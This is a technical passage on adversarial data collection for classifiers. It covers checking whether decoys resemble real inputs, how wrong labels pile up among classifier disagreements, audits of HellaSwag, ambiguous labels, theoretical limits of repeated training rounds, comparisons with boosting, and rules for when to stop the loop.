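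### Checking the likeness

The most direct check is to ask people whether a decoy looks real. In ToxiGen, about 90 percent of a sample of the machine-written statements could pass as human. But people miss patterns that a classifier can use. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) cites detectors that could identify long articles from that period's generators about 97 percent of the time.

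A stricter check is to train a new discriminator, like the one used to estimate density ratios, on some of the decoys and an equal number of real examples, then test it on the rest. If decoys and real examples are indistinguishable, its accuracy should fall to one half. For a threat classifier, the developer would compare harmless decoys only with real harmless messages, and threatening decoys only with real threats, because the classes are supposed to differ. This check doesn't suit a detector of AI-written text, because the label is the text's source. If decoys reduced every discriminator's accuracy to one half, the detector's task would be impossible.

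The discriminator has to be newly trained because an old one may detect only one kind of decoy. Scialom and colleagues trained a discriminator on summaries for which the generator always chose its most likely next word. The discriminator gave such summaries an average 17 percent probability of being human. When the same generator instead drew words at random according to its probabilities, the average rose to 84 percent, higher than the 79 percent for human-written summaries. Training on several kinds of output made the discriminator's scores more consistent across them, but the average for human-written summaries fell to 69 percent.

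The classifier used to check how well decoys imitate real examples has to be strong, because a weak one can miss differences that a stronger one would detect. On Bakhtin and colleagues' news passages, a classifier that only added up a weight for each word scored 58.6 percent, which would suggest a fairly good imitation, but their main classifier scored 88.4 percent on the same kind of passages.

Comparing measured features, such as length, punctuation and vocabulary, takes less work and shows what needs fixing. Epoch AI noticed that GPT-5.5 wrote about one and a half times as much as requested, so Epoch AI cut the model's passages at a sentence boundary. Only GPT-5.5's passages then ended mid-thought, which gave them away, so Epoch AI also removed the last sentences of other passages. Another precaution is to compare detectors on texts of similar length. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing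 the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) did this for seven detectors and found their ranking stayed the same.

Texts that match on such features can still be told apart. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. With a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of human passages, it caught 1.4 percent of the prose by leading models and none of the proofs. Their large detector caught more than 93 percent of each.

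Decoys that score as more similar to real attacks can still be less useful for training. Sinha and colleagues measured similarity with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text as a whole. TextFooler's output was closer to the second round of human attacks than the direct imitations were, but training on it lowered accuracy on that round, while training on the imitations raised it. TextFooler changes only a few words of a real attack, so its output scores as similar but adds little that the classifier hasn't already seen.

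### When an imitation is too good

Decoys that are hard for the classifier are usually not typical of real inputs. In the message example from the previous section, 85 percent of the challenger's decoys were sarcastic, compared with 20 percent of real messages. A discriminator that only checked for sarcasm would correctly tell decoys from real messages about 83 percent of the time, even if every decoy were realistic. A developer who wants hard decoys should therefore compare sarcastic decoys with real sarcastic messages, and accept that the overall mix will look unusual.

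Making decoys harder can also make individual ones unrealistic. *Automatic Radiology Report Generation by Learning with Increasingly Hard Negatives* (2023) describes training a system to write reports on medical images, using synthetic wrong reports as negatives. Harder negatives made the system's reports worse, apparently because the negatives no longer resembled reports. The remedy was to restrict the search to negatives that still did. Harder decoys may also improve a classifier only slightly. Bakhtin and colleagues' classifier reached 82.9 percent on novels when it trained with one random decoy per real passage, 84.2 percent with three, and 84.6 percent when it used only the hardest of three.

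The opposite danger is a decoy so good that its label is wrong, as with some of HellaSwag's "wrong" endings. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods* when they trained a classifier to judge whether a conversation is coherent. They removed segments from real conversations, had a language model fill the gaps, and labeled the results incoherent. The label was false whenever the model had filled the gaps well.

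They solved this by deliberately weakening the model that fills the gaps. Their method takes a small model with probabilities p_small and a large one with probabilities p_large, and samples from

log p_weak = log p_small − γ (log p_large − log p_small) + constant

The difference in parentheses shows which words the larger model makes more likely than the smaller one does. Subtracting it moves the output away from those words, and γ sets how far. Suppose the smaller model gives a sensible reply and an odd one a probability of 50 percent each, while the larger model gives them 80 and 20 percent. With γ = 1, the weakened distribution gives the sensible reply 20 percent and the odd one 80 percent. The rest of the conversation is still real, so the topic and style mostly match.

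Lu and colleagues compared the resulting classifiers' scores with human ratings of coherence, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When a single model filled the gaps without weakening, the correlation fell as the model got better, from 0.31 with a small model to 0.19 with a medium one and 0.09 with a large one. The weakened distribution, built from the same small and large models, gave 0.49. Replacing only one short segment gave 0.12, while replacing up to four segments or whole turns gave 0.42. On a second set of conversations, the best of these versions reached only 0.20, though competing methods did no better.

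Coherence depends only on the text, so a perfect imitation of a coherent conversation is also coherent. Authorship depends on where the text came from, so machine-written text is still machine-written even if it imitates human writing so well that no detector could tell. Labeling is harder when a person writes a text and a model rewrites it. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of human abstracts, and Pangram then flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the label is supposed to describe the wording or the ideas.

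Huang and colleagues tried to settle this by adding a third class for human text polished by AI. For training examples, they had language models rewrite human passages for fluency, all with the same prompt. The new detectors rarely mistook polished passages for fully generated ones, including polished peer reviews from another dataset. On recent scientific papers, however, the detectors labeled at most 1.1 percent of the text in any month as polished and up to 31.1 percent as generated. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that people now use AI for much more than polishing. It could also mean that rewrites from one prompt do not look much like the polishing scientists actually do.

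## How labels are checked, and what wrong labels do to the loop

When a classifier disagrees with a decoy's label, the label may be wrong. A loop that collects disagreements therefore also collects wrong labels, which make up a larger share of those disagreements as the classifier improves.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a challenger writes 10,000 candidates for a classifier with two classes, and 1 percent of them have the wrong label. The classifier errs on 2 percent of the inputs, whether or not the label is right. It disagrees with 198 of the 9,900 right labels, because it misclassifies those inputs, and with 98 of the 100 wrong labels, because it classifies those inputs correctly. A third of the 296 disagreements are wrong labels. In general, if m is the share of wrong labels and e is the classifier's error rate,

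share of wrong labels among disagreements = m(1 − e) / (m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e)

| Classifier's error rate | Genuine mistakes | Wrong labels | Disagreements | Share that are wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 98 | 296 | 33% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 198 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 99.5 | 149 | 67% |

As the classifier improves, it makes fewer genuine mistakes, but the number of wrong labels stays near 100. When its true error rate is 0.5 percent, it appears to fail on 1.49 percent of the candidates, about three times as many. Retraining it on the candidates where it disagrees with the labels would give it two false corrections for every real one.

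A machine challenger may well mislabel more than 1 percent of its examples. In ToxiGen, for example, readers judged that about a third of the unsteered statements from hateful prompts were not hateful. If 10 percent of the labels were wrong and the classifier erred on 2 percent of inputs, 84 percent of the disagreements between label and classifier would be due to wrong labels.

In the first row of the table, only two of the 9,704 candidates on which the classifier and the label agree have wrong labels, so it makes sense to check the disagreements first. Nie and colleagues did this for Adversarial NLI and added the examples that the model got right to the training set unchecked. The calculation assumes that the labelers' errors and the classifier's errors are unrelated. If people tend to mislabel the same inputs that the classifier gets wrong, more of the wrong labels will be among the unchecked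 examples.

Adversarial NLI shows the predicted trend. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.68 percent of the examples. Checkers confirmed the writer's label on 18.33 percent of all examples, or about 62 percent of the disagreements. In the second and third rounds, which used stronger models, they confirmed just under half. Some of the rejected examples were probably debatable rather than wrong, and the third round also used new kinds of passage, so better models may not explain the whole drop.

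With current models, nearly all the disagreements can come from errors in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from three physics benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. In the others, the question or the reference answer was flawed, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer.

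Humanity's Last Exam is especially exposed to this problem because its filter kept only questions that leading models got wrong according to the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The repairs raised the average accuracy of eight models by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

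The same signal can help find bad labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test of statistical reasoning in which the researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answers in the key of a high-school exam, but the other flagged questions were hard or depended on an image or another question. So some apparent label noise is real model failure. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from 15 benchmarks and found that the leading models of the day still failed some elementary-school math problems, failures that the wrong labels had obscured.

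### Checks by people

The usual check is to have other people label the example independently. Nie and colleagues showed each apparent success to two other workers. If the two disagreed, they asked a third to break the tie, and they discarded examples that remained in dispute.

Voting works well against careless errors. If each of three checkers independently gets one example in ten wrong, and an example stands when at least two confirm its label, a wrong label survives with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. Of the 149 disagreements in the table's last row, the vote would keep about 48 genuine classifier mistakes and three wrong labels. But voting offers little protection if the checkers share a misconception.

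For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues showed workers a caption with six endings, the real one and five that the filter had selected. Workers picked the best and second-best endings and rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish. They rated 80.3 percent of the real endings likely, but also 33.3 percent of the generated endings, which were supposed to be wrong. They called 9.1 percent of the generated endings gibberish.

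The researchers accepted the real ending as the right answer only if the worker ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7 percent of the time. They dropped generated endings that the worker had called gibberish or ranked first, but one rated likely and ranked second could still be used as a wrong answer. After about 1,000 examples, they switched to one worker per example, with periodic checks, for the remaining 112,000. Pairs of workers had agreed on the likely, unlikely or gibberish rating only 64 percent of the time, so a second worker would probably have rated many of the later endings differently.

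HellaSwag's checks were more thorough. After each worker's answer, Zellers and colleagues kept the real ending and the three generated endings that workers liked least, and replaced the other two generated endings with new ones. They gave more weight to workers whose past choices had been more reliable. Human accuracy on the video captions rose from 60 to 94 percent, partly because they kept only the 25,000 caption contexts on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending. BERT's accuracy also rose during the checks, so some of the earlier difficulty had come from endings that weren't really wrong.

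The researchers also disqualified workers who tended to prefer generated endings to real ones. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful people who find a generated ending more plausible. High agreement among the remaining workers is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the researchers selected those workers partly for agreeing with the labels.

### Checks by programs and by other models

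For some tasks, a program can check a label by running the input. A developer can test whether a script is a webshell by running it on an isolated machine and seeing whether it accepts an intruder's commands. But the run shows only what the script did under those conditions, so a webshell that waits for a password or a particular date would look harmless.

A program that compares answers can also reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form. In one physics question that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's grading program gave the model no credit. Errors of this kind accounted for most of the apparent failures on two of the three benchmarks. A loop with such a checker would keep finding the same false blind spot however much the classifier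 improved.

A stronger model can judge labels that no program can compute. Kazoom and colleagues require three judges to all agree. This removes many wrong labels, but it also discards any decoy that fools even one judge, so examples of a blind spot that the judges share with the classifier never reach the training set.

Adding more judges may not help on very hard inputs. *FUSE* (2026) describes a test in which model judges picked the best of 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Picking at random would have been right 52.1 percent of the time. A simple combination of the judges was right 51.4 percent of the time, the best single judge 53.5 percent, and the paper's more careful method of combining judges 54.3 percent. Deciding whether a message is a threat is usually much easier than grading answers to these questions, so judges should do better in most classification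 tasks.

Judges can also miss fabricated evidence. *UQ* (2025) gave models questions that nobody had answered and used other models as judges to screen the answers. Answers to 144 questions passed the screening. People could check the answers to 91 of those questions, and most were wrong. The judges often missed citations to references that didn't exist.

### An audit of HellaSwag

People checked HellaSwag in several rounds, but a later audit still found many problems. The audit appeared in *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), an earlier version of *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review all 10,042 validation questions. They told the model which ending was labeled correct, then asked whether the text was grammatical and made sense, and how plausible each ending was.

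| Problem | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question text | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| No good ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Other endings as good as the official one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |

The grammar figures are more reliable than the last row. For the later version of the audit, two people reviewed 100 questions, this time alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model agreed with one person 76 percent of the time and with the other 80 percent on whether the question text was grammatical, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (78 percent). But when all three listed other endings that fit equally well, the model's lists overlapped by only 3 percent with each person's, and the two people's lists overlapped by 7 percent. Chizhov and colleagues considered these judgments too subjective to use in the rest of that version, so the 21.1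 percent figure is best read as one model's opinion.

The audit also tested ten models on the endings alone. On 50 percent of the questions, at least five models chose the official answer, compared with about 8 percent expected from independent guessing. All ten chose it on 18 percent. So even a question with an undisputed label may not test what it is supposed to.

Chizhov and colleagues filtered the validation set to 1,525 questions, about 15 percent of the original, and named the subset GoldenSwag. They removed questions with the problems in the table, with grammatical errors in any ending, or with endings of very different lengths. They also removed questions that at least seven of the ten models had answered without the question text. The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on the full set, and the smaller ones lower. Without the question text, the smaller models fell below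 chance, partly because the last filter used the same models.

### Inputs with more than one defensible label

Some inputs are ambiguous, so even a careful checker can't find a single right label, and selecting for difficulty tends to collect them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a version of AFLite with 18 models on SNLI and MNLI, a similar dataset drawn from more kinds of writing. Five workers had labeled each example. The stronger the model used in the filter, the less those workers had agreed on the examples it kept. The researchers could not tell whether those examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

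Voting is much less effective against ambiguity than against carelessness. Suppose 60 percent of readers would call a message a threat and 40 percent would call it harmless. If the writer labels it harmless and the classifier labels it a threat, at least two of three checkers will side with the writer 35 percent of the time. The message then enters the training set as a confirmed mistake, even though most readers would agree with the classifier. If the two labels were swapped, the checkers would side with the writer 65 percent of the time. In both cases, the confirmed label is treated as certain in the training data.

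Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, tested how adversarial data affects a model's confidence. They pointed out that looking for disagreement can collect too many ambiguous examples, while discarding disputed ones can leave too few, and that either could distort confidence. A language inference model they trained only on adversarial data was more overconfident than one trained on ordinary data, especially on ambiguous inputs. Training on both kinds of data reduced the overconfidence.

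Their test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled each example. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the dataset's creators chose examples on which the original workers had split or models' predictions differed greatly from the majority label. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced the dataset and measures disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same label. The average entropy was 0.80 for the SNLI examples in ChaosNLI and 0.31 for a sample of SNLI examples on which all five original workers had agreed, so a larger group may still disagree somewhat about an example that five workers labeled unanimously.

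One remedy is to train on the whole distribution of labels. The usual training loss for one example is

loss = −Σ t_k log p_k

where t_k is the target for class k and p_k is the model's probability for that class. If 60 of 100 people say "threat" and the developer records only the majority label, the loss is lowest when the model gives "threat" a probability of 1. If the targets are 0.6 and 0.4, it is lowest at 0.6. *Embracing Ambiguity* (2021) reports that models trained this way came closer to the distribution of human judgments. The obstacle is cost, since two or three checkers per decoy give only a rough estimate of the distribution.

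Distributions also mix mistakes with real differences of interpretation, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) objects that modeling disagreement does not explain it. To separate mistakes from real differences, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people label 500 MNLI examples and explain each label. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same people judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if it had no valid reason, and an example counted as ambiguous if two different labels had valid reasons. The procedure took 7,732 judgments. GPT-4 found errors better than the other automatic methods but worse than people.

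## How repeated rounds improve a classifier, and when the gains stop

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that a classifier isn't guaranteed to keep improving with every round, even if the challenger keeps finding mistakes. In their model, the first few rounds help if the classifier starts out accurate enough, but after that the error can stay at about the same level however many rounds the developer runs.

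### A model of the loop

The developer starts with a distribution D_0, the mix of inputs that ordinary data collection provides. The target distribution is D. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier h_t on the current training mix D_t.
2. The challenger returns the errors of h_t, in the proportions in which they occur in the target distribution.
3. The next training mix, D_(t+1), consists of D_0 and the errors of every classifier so far, in equal shares.

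The second classifier, h_1, therefore trains on equal parts starting data and h_0's errors. The third, h_2, trains on equal parts starting data, h_0's errors and h_1's errors. Shirali and colleagues call this design a path because the steps follow one another in a single line. Their analysis assumes only two classes, unlimited data and, at first, correct labels.

A learner is ε-approximate if its error on any training mix is at most ε above the lowest possible error. If the labels are correct and the type of classifier is flexible enough, the lowest possible error is zero, so a learner with ε = 0.01 gets at least 99 percent of each training mix right. The definition allows the errors to fall on any examples within the remaining 1 percent, and most of the results below depend on that freedom. The final prediction is the majority vote of all the classifiers.

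### What three classifiers can achieve

Suppose first that the learner is perfect, so ε is zero. Then h_0 can make mistakes only on kinds of input missing from the starting data, such as sarcastic messages. Its errors become part of the training mix for h_1 and h_2, so both get those inputs right. h_2 also trains on h_1's errors and gets them right. No two classifiers share an error, so a majority vote of the three is always right, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are.

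The newest classifier on its own has no such guarantee, because it could still be a bad one. Shirali and colleagues proved only that the number of bad classifiers is limited. With a perfect learner, at most 20 classifiers in the whole sequence can have an error above 5 percent, because each of those uncovers at least another 5 percent of the inputs for later classifiers to learn.

Real learners make some errors on their training mix. Take the case where the starting and target distributions are the same, and let E_t be the set of inputs that h_t gets wrong. The first classifier errs on at most ε of the inputs. For the second,

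½ P(E_1) + ½ P(E_1 | E_0) ≤ ε

The first term is its error on ordinary inputs and the second its error on h_0's mistakes. Neither term can be negative, so neither probability can exceed 2ε. The third classifier's training mix has three parts, so its error on each part is at most 3ε. This limits how many errors each pair can share:

| Pair | Errors of the earlier classifier | Share of these that the later one also gets wrong | Shared errors | Per 100,000 inputs if ε = 0.01 |
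|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_0 and h_1 | at most ε | at most 2ε | at most 2ε² | 20 |
| h_0 and h_2 | at most ε | at most 3ε | at most 3ε² | 30 |
| h_1 and h_2 | at most 2ε | at most 3ε | at most 6ε² | 60 |

The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.0011, about a ninth of the 0.01 allowed for a single classifier. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.11, which is worse than the 0.1 already guaranteed for a single classifier.

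The sum is somewhat too high, because a classifier can't reach all its limits at once. The two probabilities for h_1 add up to at most 2ε, and the three for h_2 to at most 3ε. The worst combination within those totals gives 6ε², which is 0.0006 for ε = 0.01 and 0.06 for ε = 0.1.

The guarantee is weaker if the starting data differ from the target distribution. For each pair of available classifiers, Shirali and colleagues compare how often the two disagree under each distribution. They use the largest gap between these two rates as their measure of the difference, and add 8ε times that gap to the bound. If the gap is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, the bound rises by 0.004, from 0.0011 to 0.0051. This removes most of the benefit, even though the challenger searches the target distribution itself.

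### Why more rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also proved that, for any number of rounds from three up and any weighting of the training mix and the votes, there are cases where the vote's error is at least ε²/8.

An example with ε = 0.1 shows how this can happen. There are 800 equally common inputs, one of which is the blind spot. Each of 20 successive classifiers gets the blind spot and 19 other inputs wrong, a different 19 each time, so each errs on only 2.5 percent of the inputs. The challenger reports the blind spot every time, but always as one error among 20, so it never makes up more than 5 percent of a training mix. A learner that is allowed 10 percent error can keep getting it wrong.

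The 21st classifier can then repeat the first one's mistakes exactly. The training mix now has 21 parts, and the first classifier's errors make up less than 5 percent of it. If the new classifier gets all of those wrong, its total error on the mix is 9.4 percent, still within the allowance. Losing something learned in earlier training is called catastrophic forgetting. Changing the weights doesn't prevent it, because the weights must add up to 1, so at least one of the 20 sets of errors has a weight of 5 percent or less. The cycle can continue forever. Since every classifier gets the blind spot wrong, no vote among them can correct it, and the vote's error never falls below 1 in 800 (ε²/8).

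The error could still fall considerably after the third classifier without contradicting either theorem, because the upper bound of 11ε² is 88 times the lower bound of ε²/8. But no path, however long, can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than ε².

### Inputs with random labels

So far every input has had one right label. Shirali and colleagues also considered a target distribution in which some inputs have labels set by coin flips, a crude stand-in for ambiguous messages on which people disagree. Suppose these are 5 percent of the inputs and ε is 0.01. Any classifier gets half of them wrong, which is 2.5 percent of all inputs, and its errors on the rest are at most another 1 percent of all inputs. So at least 2.5/3.5, or 71 percent, of what the challenger returns is coin-flip inputs. If the developer mixes the challenger's data half and half with the original data, coin-flip inputs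 make up at least 38 percent of the next training mix. The calculation in the proof shows that their share stays at about 30 percent or more through five rounds of decoys.

A better learner makes this worse, for the same reason that wrong labels make up a larger share of apparent mistakes as a classifier improves. With ε = 0.001, the coin flips account for at least 96 percent of the first set of errors. No classifier can learn anything from them, and they displace inputs in the training mix that it could learn from. This is a good reason to remove disputed examples before training, despite the drawback that Li and Michael pointed out.

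### Layers of rounds

To get below ε², Shirali and colleagues ran the loop with a whole path in place of each single classifier. Three classifiers form a group and vote. The challenger finds the errors in that vote, which go into the training mix for a second group of three. The errors in both groups' votes then go into the mix for a third group. The final prediction is a vote among the three groups. All nine classifiers have to be trained in sequence, since groups trained separately might reveal the same weaknesses.

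When the starting and target distributions agree, the error of this layered design is at most 543ε³, and in the worst case it is at least ε³/2. With ε = 0.01, the upper bound is 0.00054, about half the 0.0011 bound for a single group. When ε is above about 0.02, the layered design has a higher upper bound than a single group, so the theory doesn't guarantee any benefit from the six extra classifiers.

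The layered design compares even less favorably with a long path. Its upper bound is below the path's worst case only when 543ε³ is less than ε²/8, which means ε must be under about 0.023 percent. At the error rates most developers deal with, the theorems don't establish that nine classifiers in layers do better than nine in a single path. A third layer would take 27 classifiers, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no real project that had run more than 20 rounds.

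### The link to boosting

Boosting combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one by concentrating each one's training on inputs that earlier ones found hard. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, gave the original construction, which also uses three classifiers and a vote. The first trains on ordinary examples. The second trains on a mix of which the first gets exactly half right, so copying the first would be no better than guessing. The third trains only on inputs where the first two disagree, which are the only inputs where its vote matters. If each classifier errs on at most α of its own training mix, the vote errs on at most

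3α² − 2α³

With α = 0.1 this is 0.028, compared with the bound of 0.11 for three classifiers in a path. The vote improves on a single classifier for every α below one half, so the construction can be repeated, with each vote serving as one of three classifiers at the next level. For a starting error of 40 percent, the bound falls to 35 percent after one level, 28 after two, 20 after three, 10 after four, 2.8 after five and 0.24 after six. The bound keeps falling with each added level, but six levels can take 729 classifiers.

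Two levels of Schapire's construction use nine classifiers, the same number as the layered design, and reduce the error to about 27ε⁴, while the layered design only reaches the order of ε³. The difference comes from where each design looks for the second group's mistakes. Schapire's construction looks only within the second group's own training mix, half of which consists of the first group's errors, so the second group's vote misses at most a fraction of about 6ε² of those errors. In the layered design, the challenger always searches the target distribution, where the first group's errors are rare, and the second group's vote may miss a fraction of up to 9ε of them. A developer could borrow from Schapire by asking the challenger for inputs on which two classifiers disagree, as well as inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

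Boosting has practical costs of its own. Schapire's method draws ordinary labeled examples until it finds the kind it needs. If the first classifier errs once in 1,000 inputs, that means about 1,000 examples for each mistake, which is the wait that a challenger is supposed to shorten. Shirali and colleagues also analyzed a version of the loop that works like AdaBoost, a later and more popular boosting method. After t rounds its error is at most

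e^(−(1 − 2ε)² t / 2)

so with ε = 0.1 it falls below 1 percent within 15 rounds. They considered it impractical for collecting data. The weight of each input depends on a sum over all possible inputs, and the developer may have no way to sample from the target distribution.

### How far the theory applies to real projects

The lower bound shows that a bad sequence of classifiers exists, but not how often one occurs. Shirali and colleagues studied this in simulations on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. For each dataset, they trained a small network and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so they knew some classifier made no errors on them. They then ran the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI. A program took the challenger's place and gave misclassified examples more weight. Each new network started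 from different random values. On both datasets, the vote's error leveled off without reaching zero.

Runs that ended with high error tended to resemble the theoretical worst case. Shirali and colleagues measured the share of errors common to two classifiers that the vote also made, which is 100 percent in the worst case. After four rounds in one simulation and six in the other, this share correlated with the vote's final error at 0.46 and 0.68. The vote's own error at the same early point predicted its final error poorly. Developers may therefore learn more from the errors that successive classifiers have in common than from the current score.

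These simulations suggest the stall is more than a mathematical curiosity, but they probably can't be used to predict when a current classifier would stall. The networks were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the first ones classified only 73 and 68 percent of their training examples correctly. The program never added a new input, and the reported errors are on training examples. A large modern network can often fit nearly all of its training examples, so its mistakes are mostly on new inputs, which the simulations left out.

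The theory assumes, too optimistically, that the challenger finds every error of every classifier in exactly the right proportions. Challengers trained for success tend to settle on a few tricks, as in Tava's experiments. A blind spot that the challenger never finds gets no extra weight in training, so even a perfect learner can keep it. Shirali and colleagues note that this optimistic assumption makes their negative results stronger, but it also makes the positive ones harder to rely on.

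The theory assumes a worst-case learner, whose errors can be any set that fits within ε, including one arranged to protect a blind spot. No ordinary training method chooses its errors that way, though successive classifiers may still share a blind spot for other reasons, such as having the same design or facing inherently difficult inputs. The theory also keeps ε fixed, whereas a developer whose classifier has stalled can switch to a larger model. The theory therefore shows only that stalling is possible, which is consistent with *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which describes progress that "can stall after a few iterations".

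In the model, success also means a low error rate on a fixed target distribution. An error rate of 1 in 800 may be good enough by that standard, but it may not be for a threat filter, because attackers reuse whatever gets through and so change the distribution.

### Learners that keep every correction

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a learner deploys a classifier, receives one input that the classifier got wrong, along with the right label, and deploys another classifier. The learner can require each new classifier to agree with every correction so far, so that earlier corrections aren't forgotten. The framework dates from 1988.

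How quickly repeated rounds improve a classifier depends on which of its mistakes the challenger reports. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 code words marks a message as a threat, and the learner has to guess which. When it guesses wrong, the challenger can show either that the guessed word is harmless or that the real code word is a threat. A hostile challenger always shows the first, which eliminates one word at a time and can take 999 rounds. A challenger that picks between the two at random reveals the code word half the time, so the learner needs about two corrections on average.

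Braverman and colleagues extended this to any symmetric challenger, meaning one that would return the same input if the learner's classifier and the correct one traded places. Challengers that pick a mistake at random, or always return the simplest one, qualify. The argument for random mistakes is roughly as follows. When two of the remaining candidates (the classifiers that fit every correction so far) disagree on an input, at most one of them gives the majority's label. Because of this symmetry, the learner can choose what to deploy, partly at random, so that at least half the time, no more than half of the candidates give the correct label for the input the challenger returns. The correction then eliminates at least half of them. With 1,000 candidates, ten halvings are enough, and they take at most about 20 rounds on average.

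The general bound depends on the Littlestone dimension of the set of available classifiers. This is the largest number of two-answer questions that can be asked in a row, each chosen based on the earlier answers, such that every possible sequence of answers fits some classifier in the set. If the dimension is d, a well-chosen learner needs a number of rounds proportional to d on average, and against some symmetric challengers no learner can do better. When there are more than two classes, flagging an output as wrong doesn't by itself reveal the right label. If users give only such flags, the number of rounds can grow to the order of d × k × log k, where k is the number of classes.

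These guarantees need a finite set of classifiers that includes a perfect one. For some infinite sets, no single limit on the average number of rounds holds for every possible correct classifier. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) avoids this problem for sets whose members can be listed one by one, by assuming that the correct classifier is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The average number of rounds is then again nearly proportional to d. These results don't give a practical way to train a neural network, since nobody can keep track of every network that fits the data. But they do suggest that the stall in a path comes largely from the learner's freedom to get some old corrections wrong.

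### Replay, mixing ratios and retraining

In practice, the main defense against forgetting is replay, which means including old data in each new training set. A classifier trained only on the latest decoys could have a low training error and still get everything else wrong, including older inputs.

The protection replay gives depends on the mixing ratio. If a set of examples makes up a share w of the training mix, an ε-approximate learner can get at most ε/w of that set wrong. With equal shares, the original data are 1/21 of the mix after 20 rounds of decoys, so a learner with ε = 0.01 could get 21 percent of ordinary inputs wrong. If the developer reserves half the mix for original data, the limit falls to 2 percent. But each of the 20 sets of decoys is then 1/40 of the mix, and the classifier could get 40 percent of any one of them wrong.

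These are upper limits, and actual errors should usually be much lower. Still, no fixed ratio protects everything as the number of rounds grows. A sensible alternative is to hold back some decoys from every round, test each new classifier on each set separately, and increase the share of any set on which it has become worse. The sets could also serve as the groups that Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training requires.

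The developer also has to choose between training a new classifier from scratch and continuing from the last one. The theory doesn't show which is better, because it describes only which errors each classifier makes. Shirali and colleagues' simulations trained from scratch each time, while *AgentPolicyForge* continues from the previous classifier and mixes each round's new examples with saved ones. Continuing takes less computing. Training from scratch probably makes more sense if the classifiers will vote, since voting helps only when they make different mistakes. Many developers deploy just the newest classifier to save computing time, and the guarantees of 11ε² and 543ε³ don't apply to it.

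### When to stop

The simplest signal for when to stop is how long it takes to find a mistake. Braverman and colleagues observe that if the first error appears after n random samples from the target distribution, the classifier's error rate is probably around 1/n. A developer who needs an error rate below 1 in 1,000 could stop once first errors regularly take several thousand samples to appear. This doesn't work with a challenger that searches for mistakes, because the time also depends on the challenger's skill. If the challenger fools the classifier less often, the classifier may have improved, or the challenger may keep trying tricks that no longer work.

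Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, proposed a more formal rule. They designed it for language-model systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts or written instructions, but it needs only the results of the old and new versions on the same validation tasks. For each task, let X be 1 if the new version fixes a mistake, −1 if it introduces one, and 0 if nothing changes. The developer chooses the smallest average gain g that would justify another round, such as one percentage point. The rule then works like a series of bets that the gain is smaller than g. Each task multiplies the stake by

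1 + λ(g − X)

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.4 and g = 0.01, an unchanged task multiplies the stake by 1.004, a new mistake by 1.404 and a fixed one by 0.604. The rule opens a new series of bets every round, so that large gains early on don't hide a later stall, and it stops the loop when any series has multiplied its stake by 20. With 200 validation tasks and no changes at all, that takes four rounds.

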